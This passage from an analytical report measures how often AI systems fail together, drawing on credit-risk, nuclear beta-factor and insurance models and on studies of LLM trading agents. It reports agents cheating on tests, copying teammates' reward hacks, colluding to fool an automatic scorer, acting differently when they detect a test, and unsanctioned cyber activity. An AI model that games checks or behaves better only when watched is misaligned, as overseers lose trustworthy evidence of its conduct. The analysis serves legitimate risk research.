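Outsiders can do a rougher comparison for models that cheat more. Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes results for each of the 11 environments the scenarios belong to, so an analyst could correlate two models' cheating rates across environments. With only 11 data points, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

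### Models that misbehave in several ways

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested whether different kinds of bad behaviour occur together. In the study, 24 models from nine developers went through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, deception, protecting users' privacy and accepting shutdown. In one scenario, a user asks for help with the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass.

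Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. Correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. One general factor explained 60.2% of the differences in the models' scores, while the next component explained 7.8%.

Part of this factor is probably capability. Among the 19 models with a score on a separate index of general ability, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the alignment factor, so capability could account for about half of the factor's variation. Developers that spend heavily on one aspect of safety training may also spend heavily on the others. The failures may also be linked more directly. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

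Self-preservation was the exception, with a correlation of −0.11 with the general factor. Chance alone could easily produce a correlation this small with 24 models, so the safer conclusion is that self-preservation was unrelated to the other behaviours in this test. Petrova and Burden interpret the negative correlation as a sign that models with better overall alignment show less self-preserving behaviour. But their scoring guide gives high marks to a model that supports keeping its own off switch, so a negative correlation would mean that the better-aligned models did slightly worse on this behaviour.

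Two larger studies suggest that a single-factor explanation is too simple, at least for refusals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful, so those that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused requests.

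Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed 81 models' results on HarmBench, one of those benchmarks. A statistical model that treated refusal as a single ability predicted the results less accurately than one that split it into three: refusing direct requests, refusing requests hidden in a longer story, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

These findings are compatible with Petrova and Burden's. The benchmarks conflicted on the refusal of harmless requests, which is not among Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours. Their scenarios also cover deception and manipulation over several turns, which the refusal benchmarks barely test. But they derived their single factor from fewer models than behaviours, and they acknowledge that it may not be stable.

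Even a perfect general factor would not show that models fail on the same scenarios. Suppose models X and Y each fail 2 of 10 honesty scenarios and 2 of 10 safety scenarios, while model Z fails 6 of 10 of each. Honesty and safety failure rates are then perfectly correlated across the three models, but X and Y could fail the same four scenarios or eight different ones.

### Testing for coincidence

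Petrova and Burden released each model's score on each scenario, so readers can check which models fail together. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus each failed about 10% of the 904 scenarios, or roughly 90. If their failures were independent, they would share about nine. If they shared 50, their error correlation would be 0.5. GPT-5.2 failed about 117, so it would share about 12 failures with Claude 4.5 Sonnet by chance. Because the three models had similar pass rates, comparing their overlaps would show whether two models from the same developer fail the same scenarios more often than models from different developers.

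Some behaviours were much harder than others, which alone would produce some overlap in the models' failures. The average score was 2.56 for protecting privacy and 4.83 for behaving properly when aware of a test. An analyst could shuffle each model's failures among the scenarios for the same behaviour, as Kohli did within bands of difficulty, and see how much overlap remained.

The analyst should also restore 27 scenarios that Petrova and Burden left out of their factor analysis because every model received the same score on them. Those scenarios don't show how models differ, but any that all 24 models failed would be the most extreme cases of failing together.

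Fonseca Rivera and colleagues come closer to measuring whether failures coincide. They found 41 pairs of models with abilities so similar that a 40-item test could not distinguish them on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a typical pair still got different results on 1,052 items, about 21% of the total. Models with nearly the same safety scores can therefore fail on quite different items.

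How different depends on how often they fail. If two models both fail at rate p, and exactly one of them fails on a fraction d of the items, then both fail on p − d/2. Putting this into the formula for error correlation gives

ρ = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p)]

| Failure rate of both models | Error correlation if d = 21% |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.56 |

The 1,052 disagreements could occur with a weak correlation or a fairly strong one. The true correlation might also be somewhat higher, because the study collected only one response per item, and some disagreements would disappear if each model answered again.

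Repeated runs would help separate a stable tendency to fail from a single unlucky run. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* ran each model five times on every question in a study of ordinary errors. Comparing each of one model's five answers with each of another's gives 25 comparisons per question, which separates the two much better than one comparison would.

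The same study divides the number of cases where both models fail by the number where at least one does. This is the Jaccard index again, applied to failures instead of shareholdings. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also used it, on commonsense questions with a misleading detail, and found the most overlap among weaker open-weight models. But the index rises with the failure rate even when models fail independently. Two models that each fail half of the questions would have an index of 33%, while two that each fail a tenth would have an index of 5%. Weaker models will therefore look more alike on this measure, as would models that cheat more.

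### Opportunity as a baseline

Situations vary in how much opportunity or temptation they offer to misbehave, just as questions vary in difficulty. For example, a model can look up a task's solution only if someone has published it. Suppose half of a set of tasks have solutions online, and two models each cheat independently on 40% of those tasks and never on the others. Each model cheats on 20% of all tasks, and both cheat on 8%, twice the 4% expected if their cheating were independent across the whole set. Their error correlation is 0.25, entirely because the same tasks give both models the chance to cheat.

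As with difficulty, controlling for opportunity would eliminate the correlation, but the 8% would still matter to a company that used one model to check the other's work.

Kouremetis's study is suited to separating shared opportunity from a shared flaw. Its 1,518 audited runs cover every combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three sets of instructions once. An analyst could separate the tasks that had solutions online from those that didn't, then compare pairs of models within each group. With only 23 tasks, however, the estimate for any single pair would be very imprecise.

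### Failures at the same time

In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, exposing everyone who talked to the updated model to the same fault on the same days. A product pinned to an earlier version would have avoided the fault, so knowing that two products used GPT-4o is not enough to tell whether they failed together.

An average correlation can almost completely hide an episode like this. Suppose two products on the same model each flatter users in 5% of conversations, except for one week when an update raises the rate to 40%. If their failures are otherwise independent, their error correlation over the whole year is only about 0.04. To detect the fault, an analyst would need to record the date of each result and compare failure rates by week.

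User reports are one possible source of dates. The website behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, most about agents that did more than they were asked or were misaligned in some other general way. A sudden increase in reports about several products at the same time might point to a shared update. But nobody has verified the reports, and their number also rises when more people use agents or when a well-known incident prompts people to complain.

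Incidents at different developers can also cluster for reasons other than a shared flaw. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says that AI systems had carried out unauthorised cyber activity after being told only to complete a security test, citing incidents that include cases at OpenAI and Meta. The OpenAI and Meta cases became public within about three weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. The models may have had similar tendencies, but developers were also running similar tests, and the first disclosure may have led other developers to check their own records.

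### Traits passed on through training data

In a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues, one model passed a trait to another through data that seemed unrelated to the trait. For example, the researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too.

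The effect occurs between models that share a base. If it also transmits harmful traits, a vendor that trains its agent on another agent's output could introduce a fault that no inspection of the data would reveal. The two products might then share a failure that their common base model did not have.

It is unclear how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The 2026 follow-up therefore focuses on open-weight models, and its explanation may not apply to OpenAI's.

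Models built on different foundation models can also share weaknesses. Developers use many of the same methods to align models, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes, from a theoretical comparison, that many of these methods would fail under the same conditions. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that weaknesses generally transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations.

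### Agents that copy each other

Agents that work together can also learn to misbehave from each other during use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt.

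In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This resembles the forced selling of 2007 more than most shared AI failures do, because one agent's behaviour makes the next agent's failure more likely. Testing each agent separately would miss this effect.

According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. It would be hard to tell how much of their misbehaviour came from a shared model and how much from the messages. Vaid's method of changing only what an agent can see separates these two causes more cleanly.

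### Failures without an answer key

Misbehaviour is harder to score than an invoice amount because it often depends on what an agent was supposed to do and whether it hid what it did. One way to address this is to plant opportunities to cheat that a program can recognise. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added such opportunities to a benchmark of coding and command-line tasks and released records of the agents' actions. Because each task contains a known opportunity, an analyst could compare which models used it without relying on anyone's opinion. However, planted cheats may not resemble the ones agents invent for themselves.

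Finding unplanned cheats requires reading transcripts, and reviewers miss some. The US standards institute, NIST, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its automated tool found, but warns that the tool may have overlooked others. Random misses make models look more independent than they are. Suppose two models each cheat on 20% of tasks and both cheat on 16%, so their error correlation is 0.75. If a tool misses half of all cheats at random, it will find each model cheating on 10% of tasks and both on 4%, and the measured correlation will be 0.33.

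If models behave better when they detect a test, the measured correlation between their failures can be too low or too high. A test may show no shared failure if two models would misbehave together only in situations they treat as unobserved. A test can also show a correlation when the models' failures in realistic situations are unrelated. For example, if both models behave perfectly in the half of the scenarios that are obviously artificial, and each independently fails 20% of the time in the realistic half, the correlation across the whole test is 0.11.

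Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ways to detect when a model changes its behavior during an evaluation. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every item and sometimes only on certain ones. Models that were cautious only on certain items showed odd patterns, such as passing difficult items while failing easy ones. Checking for these patterns and comparing results with the model's past ones together caught 94 to 97% of the altered runs. However, these models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to evade such checks might be much harder to catch.

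### Graders with the same blind spots

Most large tests of alignment use an AI judge, and AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them. Petrova and Burden looked for this bias by having judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score the same set of about 450 conversations. After adjusting for how high each judge tended to score overall, they found almost no favouritism by Claude towards Claude models. Claude's scores also correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters on 50 conversations.

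Agreement between judges from different companies is less reassuring if they all overlook the same failures, which can greatly lower the measured correlation between models. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of scenarios, and each also fails independently on 10% of the rest. Any two models then have an error correlation of 0.31. If the judge misses the failures in that 5%, the measured correlation falls almost to zero. Conversely, a judge that wrongly fails every model on some scenarios would make unrelated models look alike, just as wrong reference labels can.

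The human check in Petrova and Burden's study was too small to rule out either problem. The AI judge rated only eight of the 50 conversations as clear failures, and the human raters and the judge rarely picked the same faults even when they gave similar scores. To look for a shared blind spot, people would need to review a sample of the scenarios in which the judge passed every model.

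## How likely is it that most systems fail at once?

A bank supervisor or an insurer may care more about how often nearly all systems fail together than about how often two do. The average error correlation does not determine how often nearly all fail, even if it comes from a large test with a perfect answer key.

Suppose three agents each get 10 of 100 invoices wrong, and any two of them fail together on four. The error correlation is then 0.33 for every pair. At least two patterns of failure fit these figures:

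| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents fail | 4 invoices | 0 invoices |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly one fails | 18 | 6 |
| None fails | 78 | 82 |

A firm that takes a majority vote would prefer pattern A, where the majority is wrong on 4 invoices instead of 12. A firm that needs only one of the three agents to raise an alarm would prefer pattern B, where at least one agent is always right.

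To estimate the chance that most systems fail at once, an analyst who has data on pairs of systems has to assume something about how failures cluster. Analysts in finance and nuclear engineering made different assumptions.

### A factor common to every system

Banks want to know how many of their borrowers could default in the same year. In the one-factor model, which Oldrich Vasicek published in 1987 and 1991, each borrower has a hidden score that combines the state of the economy with the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold.

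For AI systems, the score of system i on a given case would be

zᵢ = √r f + √(1 − r) εᵢ

where f is a factor common to all the systems, such as how ordinary an invoice looks, and εᵢ is particular to system i. Each follows the standard bell curve, and they are independent of each other. Any two scores have correlation r, the latent correlation, so called because nobody observes the scores. If every system fails at rate p, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(p), the point with a fraction p of the bell curve below it. For a failure rate of 1%, it is −2.33.

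For any given value of f, the systems fail independently. In a very large population, the share that fails is therefore the same as the probability that any one of them does:

share failing = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √r f) / √(1 − r)]

Half of the systems fail when the top of the fraction is zero, at f = Φ⁻¹(p)/√r. More systems fail at lower values of f, so the chance that more than half fail is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r). With p = 1% and r = 0.4, this is Φ(−2.33/0.63) = Φ(−3.68), or about 1 in 8,500.

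| Latent correlation | Error correlation | Chance that more than half fail | Share failing in the worst 1 in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Practically none | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 1 in 10 million | 15% or more |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 1 in 8,500 | 32% or more |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 1 in 215 | 84% or more |

Every system in the table fails 1% of the time at every correlation. Raising the latent correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 makes it about 47,000 times as likely that most systems fail at once.

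International rules on bank capital use the calculation in the last column, according to *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution* (van der Burgt, 2026). The calculation assumes infinitely many borrowers, but in van der Burgt's simulations it needed a substantial correction only for portfolios with fewer than 100.

How often a 1-in-8,500 failure happens depends on what counts as a trial. It happens about once in 23 years if each trial is a day, but more than 100 times in a million invoices if each trial is an invoice that every system has to read.

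### Latent correlation and error correlation

The first two columns of the table differ a great deal, and an analyst who uses an error correlation in the formula instead of a latent one will badly underestimate the risk. To convert a latent correlation r into an error correlation, an analyst calculates the probability that two scores with latent correlation r both fall below the threshold, then uses it as the joint failure rate in the usual formula for error correlation. When failures are rare, a joint failure requires two very low scores, so much of the correlation between the scores doesn't show up in the record of failures. A latent correlation of 0.4 gives an error correlation of 0.077 if systems fail 1% of the time, but 0.26 if they fail half of the time. *Graphical models for correlated defaults* (2008) gives an example in which a latent correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a default correlation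 of only 0.0059 among borrowers with high credit ratings, who rarely default.

Error correlations measured on difficult benchmarks do not carry over to systems that rarely fail. Even if the latent correlation stayed the same, the error correlation would be lower in everyday use. That drop would not be evidence that mass failures had become less likely relative to single failures.

An early version of Chen's study of 67 models, since corrected, used the correlation between the models' errors in a formula that needs the latent correlation. On mathematics problems, the errors had a correlation of 0.53, which corresponds to a latent correlation of 0.78. With 0.53, the formula predicts that all 67 models fail together on 0.16% of the problems, and with 0.78 it predicts 2.1%.

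### A shock that hits every system

Nuclear engineers worry about backup equipment that fails along with the equipment it is meant to replace. A power station may have several identical pumps so that it can afford to lose one, but the same maintenance error could disable them all. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from shocks that disable every component, and the rest occur independently. The chance that all N components fail is

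βp + (1 − βp) qᴺ, with q = (p − βp) / (1 − βp)

where q is the failure rate when there is no shock. If each system fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures come from shocks, all of them fail together 0.1% of the time. This is true of five systems or five thousand, because the second term soon becomes negligible.

Any two systems in this example have an error correlation of 0.099. A one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.454 gives the same error correlation and the same failure rate, yet the two models disagree about large failures:

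| Systems that fail | One-factor model | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than half | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than 90% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The one-factor model produces many moderate-sized clusters of failures, but all the systems almost never fail together. In the beta-factor model, either about 1% of the systems fail or all of them do. An analyst could not tell which model was right from failure rates and pairwise overlaps alone, however precisely they were measured.

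The two models differ in tail dependence, which is the limit, as failures become rarer, of the chance that a second system fails given that the first has. This limit is zero in the one-factor model, unless the latent correlation is 1, and β in the beta-factor model. With the figures above, the chance is about 11% in both models when systems fail once in 100 trials. If they failed once in 10,000 trials, it would be 1.6% in the one-factor model and still 10% in the beta-factor model.

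Siburg (2026), in *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures*, compares two models of a loan portfolio. Both have a default rate of 1% and nearly the same overall dependence, but in the worst 0.1% of scenarios the portfolio loses 18% under one model and 52% under the other.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI, starting from the finding that nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes. It calculates that if each judge misses 10% of faults, β is about 0.46, so nearly half of a judge's misses would be shared by all nine. But this calculation only converts a pairwise correlation into another model, and doesn't show that shocks affecting all nine judges at once actually occur.

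Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read web pages about chemicals and vote on which hazard warnings applied. They varied the shared fraction of failures from 0 to 100% rather than estimating it, and the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. However, they defined the fraction in terms of the best model's failures, and that model almost never failed, so their calculation allowed for few cases in which the two weaker models shared a fault and outvoted it.

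### Which assumption fits AI models better

Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 32% of items on average, with an average error correlation of 0.39. From those two figures, the one-factor model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 48 of the 1,000 items, and the beta-factor model predicts about 155. All nine were actually wrong on 51, so the one-factor model was much closer in this rough comparison.

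The one-factor model predicts joint failure less accurately as the number of AI models grows. In Chen's study, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the 2.1% that the one-factor model predicted. Giving every pair of models its own latent correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. When Chen drew smaller groups at random from the 67, the prediction was accurate for pairs but fell further short as the groups grew.

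Chen attributes the excess to a small set of problems that every model fails, which is equivalent to adding a shock to the common factor. Such a shock would be hard to notice among a few models, which often all fail anyway, but it would account for most of the joint failures in a large group. This explanation fits both studies. Still, 17 problems are not many, and every model would also fail a problem whose answer key is wrong.

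Question format also affects how often all models fail. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen never found all 52 models wrong, perhaps because at least one of so many models is likely to guess correctly. When models had to write their own answers to 79 questions from the same test, they all failed on 10. Agents rarely choose from a list in real work, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they would all fail.

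### Mortgage defaults before 2008

Investors have lost a great deal of money by relying on a model that fitted ordinary data. Before 2008, banks sold bonds backed by large pools of mortgages. They divided each pool into layers, called tranches, and investors in the safest tranche would lose money only if a very large number of borrowers defaulted. The value of that tranche therefore depended almost entirely on the tail, meaning the probability of that many defaults.

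The usual pricing method, the Gaussian copula, links borrowers through hidden scores that follow a bell curve, as the one-factor model does. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) explains that analysts pricing similar securities backed by company debt often assumed the same correlation for every pair of companies. But the market prices of different layers implied different correlations, and some prices were consistent with no correlation or with more than one. Chen found a similar inconsistency among AI models. Pairs of models implied a latent correlation of 0.78, while the number of problems that all of them failed implied 0.89.

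The data also came from good years. *WARNING* (2010), an essay on the limits of mathematics in finance, describes a popular account in which the method took its correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. The swaps had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared. The formula was not solely to blame, because managers' own analysts had warned them. The essay suggests that the managers ignored these warnings because mortgage defaults had seldom coincided and the business was profitable.

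Ordinary data gave little protection against underestimating how often extreme events happen together. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, found that most pairs of currencies and of major shares were compatible with both the Gaussian copula and an alternative that has tail dependence. If the alternative was right, the Gaussian copula could miss up to three in five of the extreme events that happen together.

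Developers of AI models have even shorter records. A test of error correlation run on a normal day doesn't include a faulty update, just as the swap prices came from a period without a national fall in house prices.

### A floor on extreme losses

Nagaraj and Lee apply the idea of a common shock to a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. In their model, the loss from agent k is

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

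where J is a shock that has size M with probability s and is otherwise zero, aₖ is the agent's exposure to the shock, and ξₖ is the agent's own loss, which averages μ. They measure extreme loss by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst fraction t of outcomes. If the average exposure is 1 and s is no greater than t, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M s / t + μ

as the number of agents grows. Adding more agents cannot bring it any lower.

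In the example, a shock with a 3% probability adds a loss of M = 1 to a baseline loss of μ = 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, where the loss is 1.15. In the other two-fifths, the loss is 0.15. The average loss across the worst 5% is therefore 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18 across all outcomes. In simulations with up to 2,048 agents, the worst-5% average settled at 0.752. Without the shock, it fell towards 0.15.

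The lower bound follows almost directly from the assumptions, as did the lower bound on the variance of correlated errors. The theorem does not show whether foundation models produce such shocks or how often. It also leaves out feedback between agents, which Nagaraj and Lee model separately.

The theorem does show which quantities matter, and one is exposure. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a firm can release an update to a few agents first, so that a bad update never reaches the rest. If this halved the average exposure, the floor in their example would fall from 0.75 to 0.45.

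The choice of t also matters. Suppose the shock had a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 3%. The expected shortfall would be 0.17 over the worst 5% of outcomes, hardly more than the ordinary expected loss of 0.151, but 1.15 over the worst 0.1%. A supervisor who looked only at the worst 5% could conclude that the shared model posed almost no extra risk.

Nagaraj and Lee consider the probability of the shock especially hard to estimate because a supervisor may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events in an entire history". Their numbers are all illustrative.

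### How insurers treat accumulation

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean the build-up of policies that a single event could trigger. Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies covering AI agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, their number would exceed about 130 only once in 1,000 years. If a tenth of the expected claims come from a shock that triggers every policy at once, the insurer still expects 100 claims a year, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 claims, costing $10 billion. An insurer that set its prices from average claims would charge the same in both cases.

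Most insurers could not do this calculation today because they do not know how many of their policies cover AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that most of the exposure is "silent", meaning it falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that do not mention AI or charge for it. One faulty model could therefore lead to claims on several kinds of policy that an insurer manages separately.

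Trout and colleagues support excluding accumulation risks that insurers cannot yet cover, such as failures at model developers. They also want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to develop or commission catastrophe scenarios. Exclusions protect the insurer but leave the loss with customers, who may not realise that their policy excludes the event most likely to affect all their suppliers at once.

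Proposals for covering the largest losses include catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by the developers of frontier models, and government backstops. In Trout and colleagues' worst case, direct damage of about $100 billion sets off an economic slowdown that costs several trillion dollars. Insurers make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues do not give a probability for this scenario.

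### Estimates that are possible now

For failures on particular tasks, testers can count how often every system fails instead of inferring it from pairs. Every system failed on 17 of Chen's 330 problems, a rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). There were no joint failures on the 130 science questions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n. To show that all the systems fail together on less than 0.1% of tasks, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks with no joint failures.

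The same test results would show how many tasks exactly one system failed, how many exactly two failed, and so on. Testers should publish these counts along with the average correlation, because the counts would distinguish pattern A from pattern B and let an analyst check whether a one-factor model fits.

The frequency of shocks that arrive over time, such as faulty updates, is much harder to estimate. If no shock has hit every product built on a foundation model in three years, the average rate could still be as high as one a year. Nuclear engineers pool records of common-cause failures from many power stations and revise their estimates periodically. AI developers could pool records of faulty updates too, although a new model or release process might make the old records a poor guide.

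### Stress tests for rare events

Stress testing means assuming that the shock has happened and measuring the damage. Nagaraj and Lee favour this approach, with a range of assumed values instead of a single estimate. Vendors could connect copies of their products to a deliberately damaged version of the foundation model, such as one that reads bracketed amounts as charges, and run them on a week of past invoices. The test would show how many products passed the error on, how much money they would have paid out before anyone noticed, and how long the firms would have needed to recheck the work.

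The insurer with 10,000 policies could then check whether it would survive a $10 billion loss without knowing how likely that loss is. It would still have to assume a probability to set a price. The loss would add $10 million a year to expected claims if its annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and $100 million if it were 1 in 100. Publishing both figures would be more honest than choosing one.

Testing with a damaged model covers only the faults the testers thought of, so supervisors would need several kinds of scenario. An outage tests whether firms can switch to another model, and a faulty update tests whether they notice a problem. An alignment failure would need its own scenario, because agents that hide what they have done could defeat the checks firms use to catch ordinary mistakes.

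## When do shared tendencies turn into a system-wide loss?

In the one-factor and beta-factor models, systems fail together only because something affects them all, and one system's failure cannot cause another's. This limitation does not matter for the five invoice products, but for funds that sell the same share, it leaves out how a small shared error can grow into a large loss.

### Feedback and similarity

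The multiplier k from the forced-selling calculation can describe any feedback of this kind. It is the amount of further action that one unit of action provokes from everyone else, so the total is again the first action divided by (1 − k). If k is zero, the first action provokes no further action. If k is negative, others act in the opposite direction, as bargain-hunters do when they buy after prices fall.

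Similarity affects the size of the first push. Suppose 100 trading agents each make errors with a standard deviation of $1 million, sometimes buying too much and sometimes too little. Independent errors mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only $10 million. With an error correlation of 0.4, it is $64 million. Feedback then multiplies either figure:

| Feedback (k) | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
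|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $7 million | $42 million |
| 0 | $10 million | $64 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $127 million |
| 0.9 | $100 million | $637 million |

Independent errors with strong feedback can do more harm than shared errors without feedback. In practice, shared errors and strong feedback often occur together, because similar agents tend to react to a falling price in the same way, which raises k.

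Correlation multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the denominator of the effective-number formula. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) uses the same expression, under the name "fragility multiplier", for the extra costs that traders with overlapping strategies impose on each other.

### What capable models have in common

Ross and colleagues, who include Andrew Lo of the August 2007 studies, tested whether language models trade alike for reasons other than mispricing. They split each trade into a part that corrects the price and a residual:

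aᵢ = λᵢG + rᵢ

where aᵢ is the number of shares agent i buys, G is the asset's true value minus its price, and λᵢ is the number of shares the agent typically buys per dollar of that gap. Suppose an asset worth $120 costs $100, and an agent's λ is 1.25. The corrective part is 25 shares. If the agent buys only 18, perhaps because the price has been falling, the residual is −7.

Seven models responded to the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five answers per scenario, estimated its λ and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs. They calculate that the variance of the average residual could not fall below 0.010 however many such models traded, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48 and an effective number of at most 2.1.

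Pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated residuals. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation in this correlation. When Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes on models' answers, replaced the MMLU-Pro scores, the figure was just under 50%. Sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect in either case.

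The provider result is weak evidence. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. The capability result is based on more data, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so they contain less information than 21 independent observations would.

Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so the residual can include a sensible response to analysts' opinions as well as error. Capable models may respond to such cues more consistently than weaker models, whose noisier answers lower the correlation between them. The test is therefore good evidence that capable models trade alike, but not that they make the same mistakes.

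### A market where everyone reads the same false comments

Ross and colleagues had language models trade alongside random traders in a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it, so each agent's trades changed what the others saw. When the agents had sound information, this feedback helped, because each step towards the true value left less for the next agent to correct.

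All three models improved pricing, but by different amounts. With no random traders left, the tracking error, or average distance between the price and the true value, was:

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Gemini had the lowest MMLU-Pro score of the three, but it kept the price closest to the true value because it traded most aggressively whenever the two differed.

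The benefit disappeared in the version with false comments that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. After the jump to $120, an agent that believed them would value the asset at $92 to $96, and would sell at $100 when it should have bought. When agents made up the whole market, tracking error reached five to seven times the baseline, and only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet pushed the price in the right direction.

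Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst. This fits the paper's claim that better models can create riskier systems, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The comments also included instructions for agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the ranking may partly reflect how closely each model follows instructions.

The simulation was also limited to a single asset, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition of the misinformation experiment only three times. They gave every agent the same false comments by design. A real market would include investors who had not read the comments or did not believe them, and who could profit by buying from the agents.

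The models were small or are now old, but newer ones may be just as easy to fool. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash. All three sold their entire position after one fake headline. They did the same when shown a hoax announcement from 2000 about the company Emulex, which had lost $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes.

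False comments or a fake headline would not necessarily start a spiral like the one in August 2007. An agent that thinks an asset is worth $94 has no reason to keep selling below $94, and Ross and colleagues describe no lender that could force it to sell. They do mention an effect closer to crowding, in which the agents ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever model they used, because they all started with the same portfolio.

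Wang and Saxena simulated something closer to a selling spiral. They started with a crash the size of the one in 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, and added 400 agents whose model leads them to sell when prices fall. The fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, without any false information. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed the extra fall.

It is unclear how many agents this would take in a real market. At a conference in May 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which prices began to move together once adaptive AI made up about 6% of the market, or even less (Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, 2026). He presented this as experimental work. The percentage probably varies between markets, because k also depends on leverage and on how much selling the market can absorb.

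### Investors who guess what others will do

When investors withdraw from a fund, the feedback comes through the fund's asset sales. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could leave early. To pay 1 to each investor who left, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, so every departure hurt those who stayed.

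The payoff from staying also depended on the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stayed would receive:

| Other investors who leave | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
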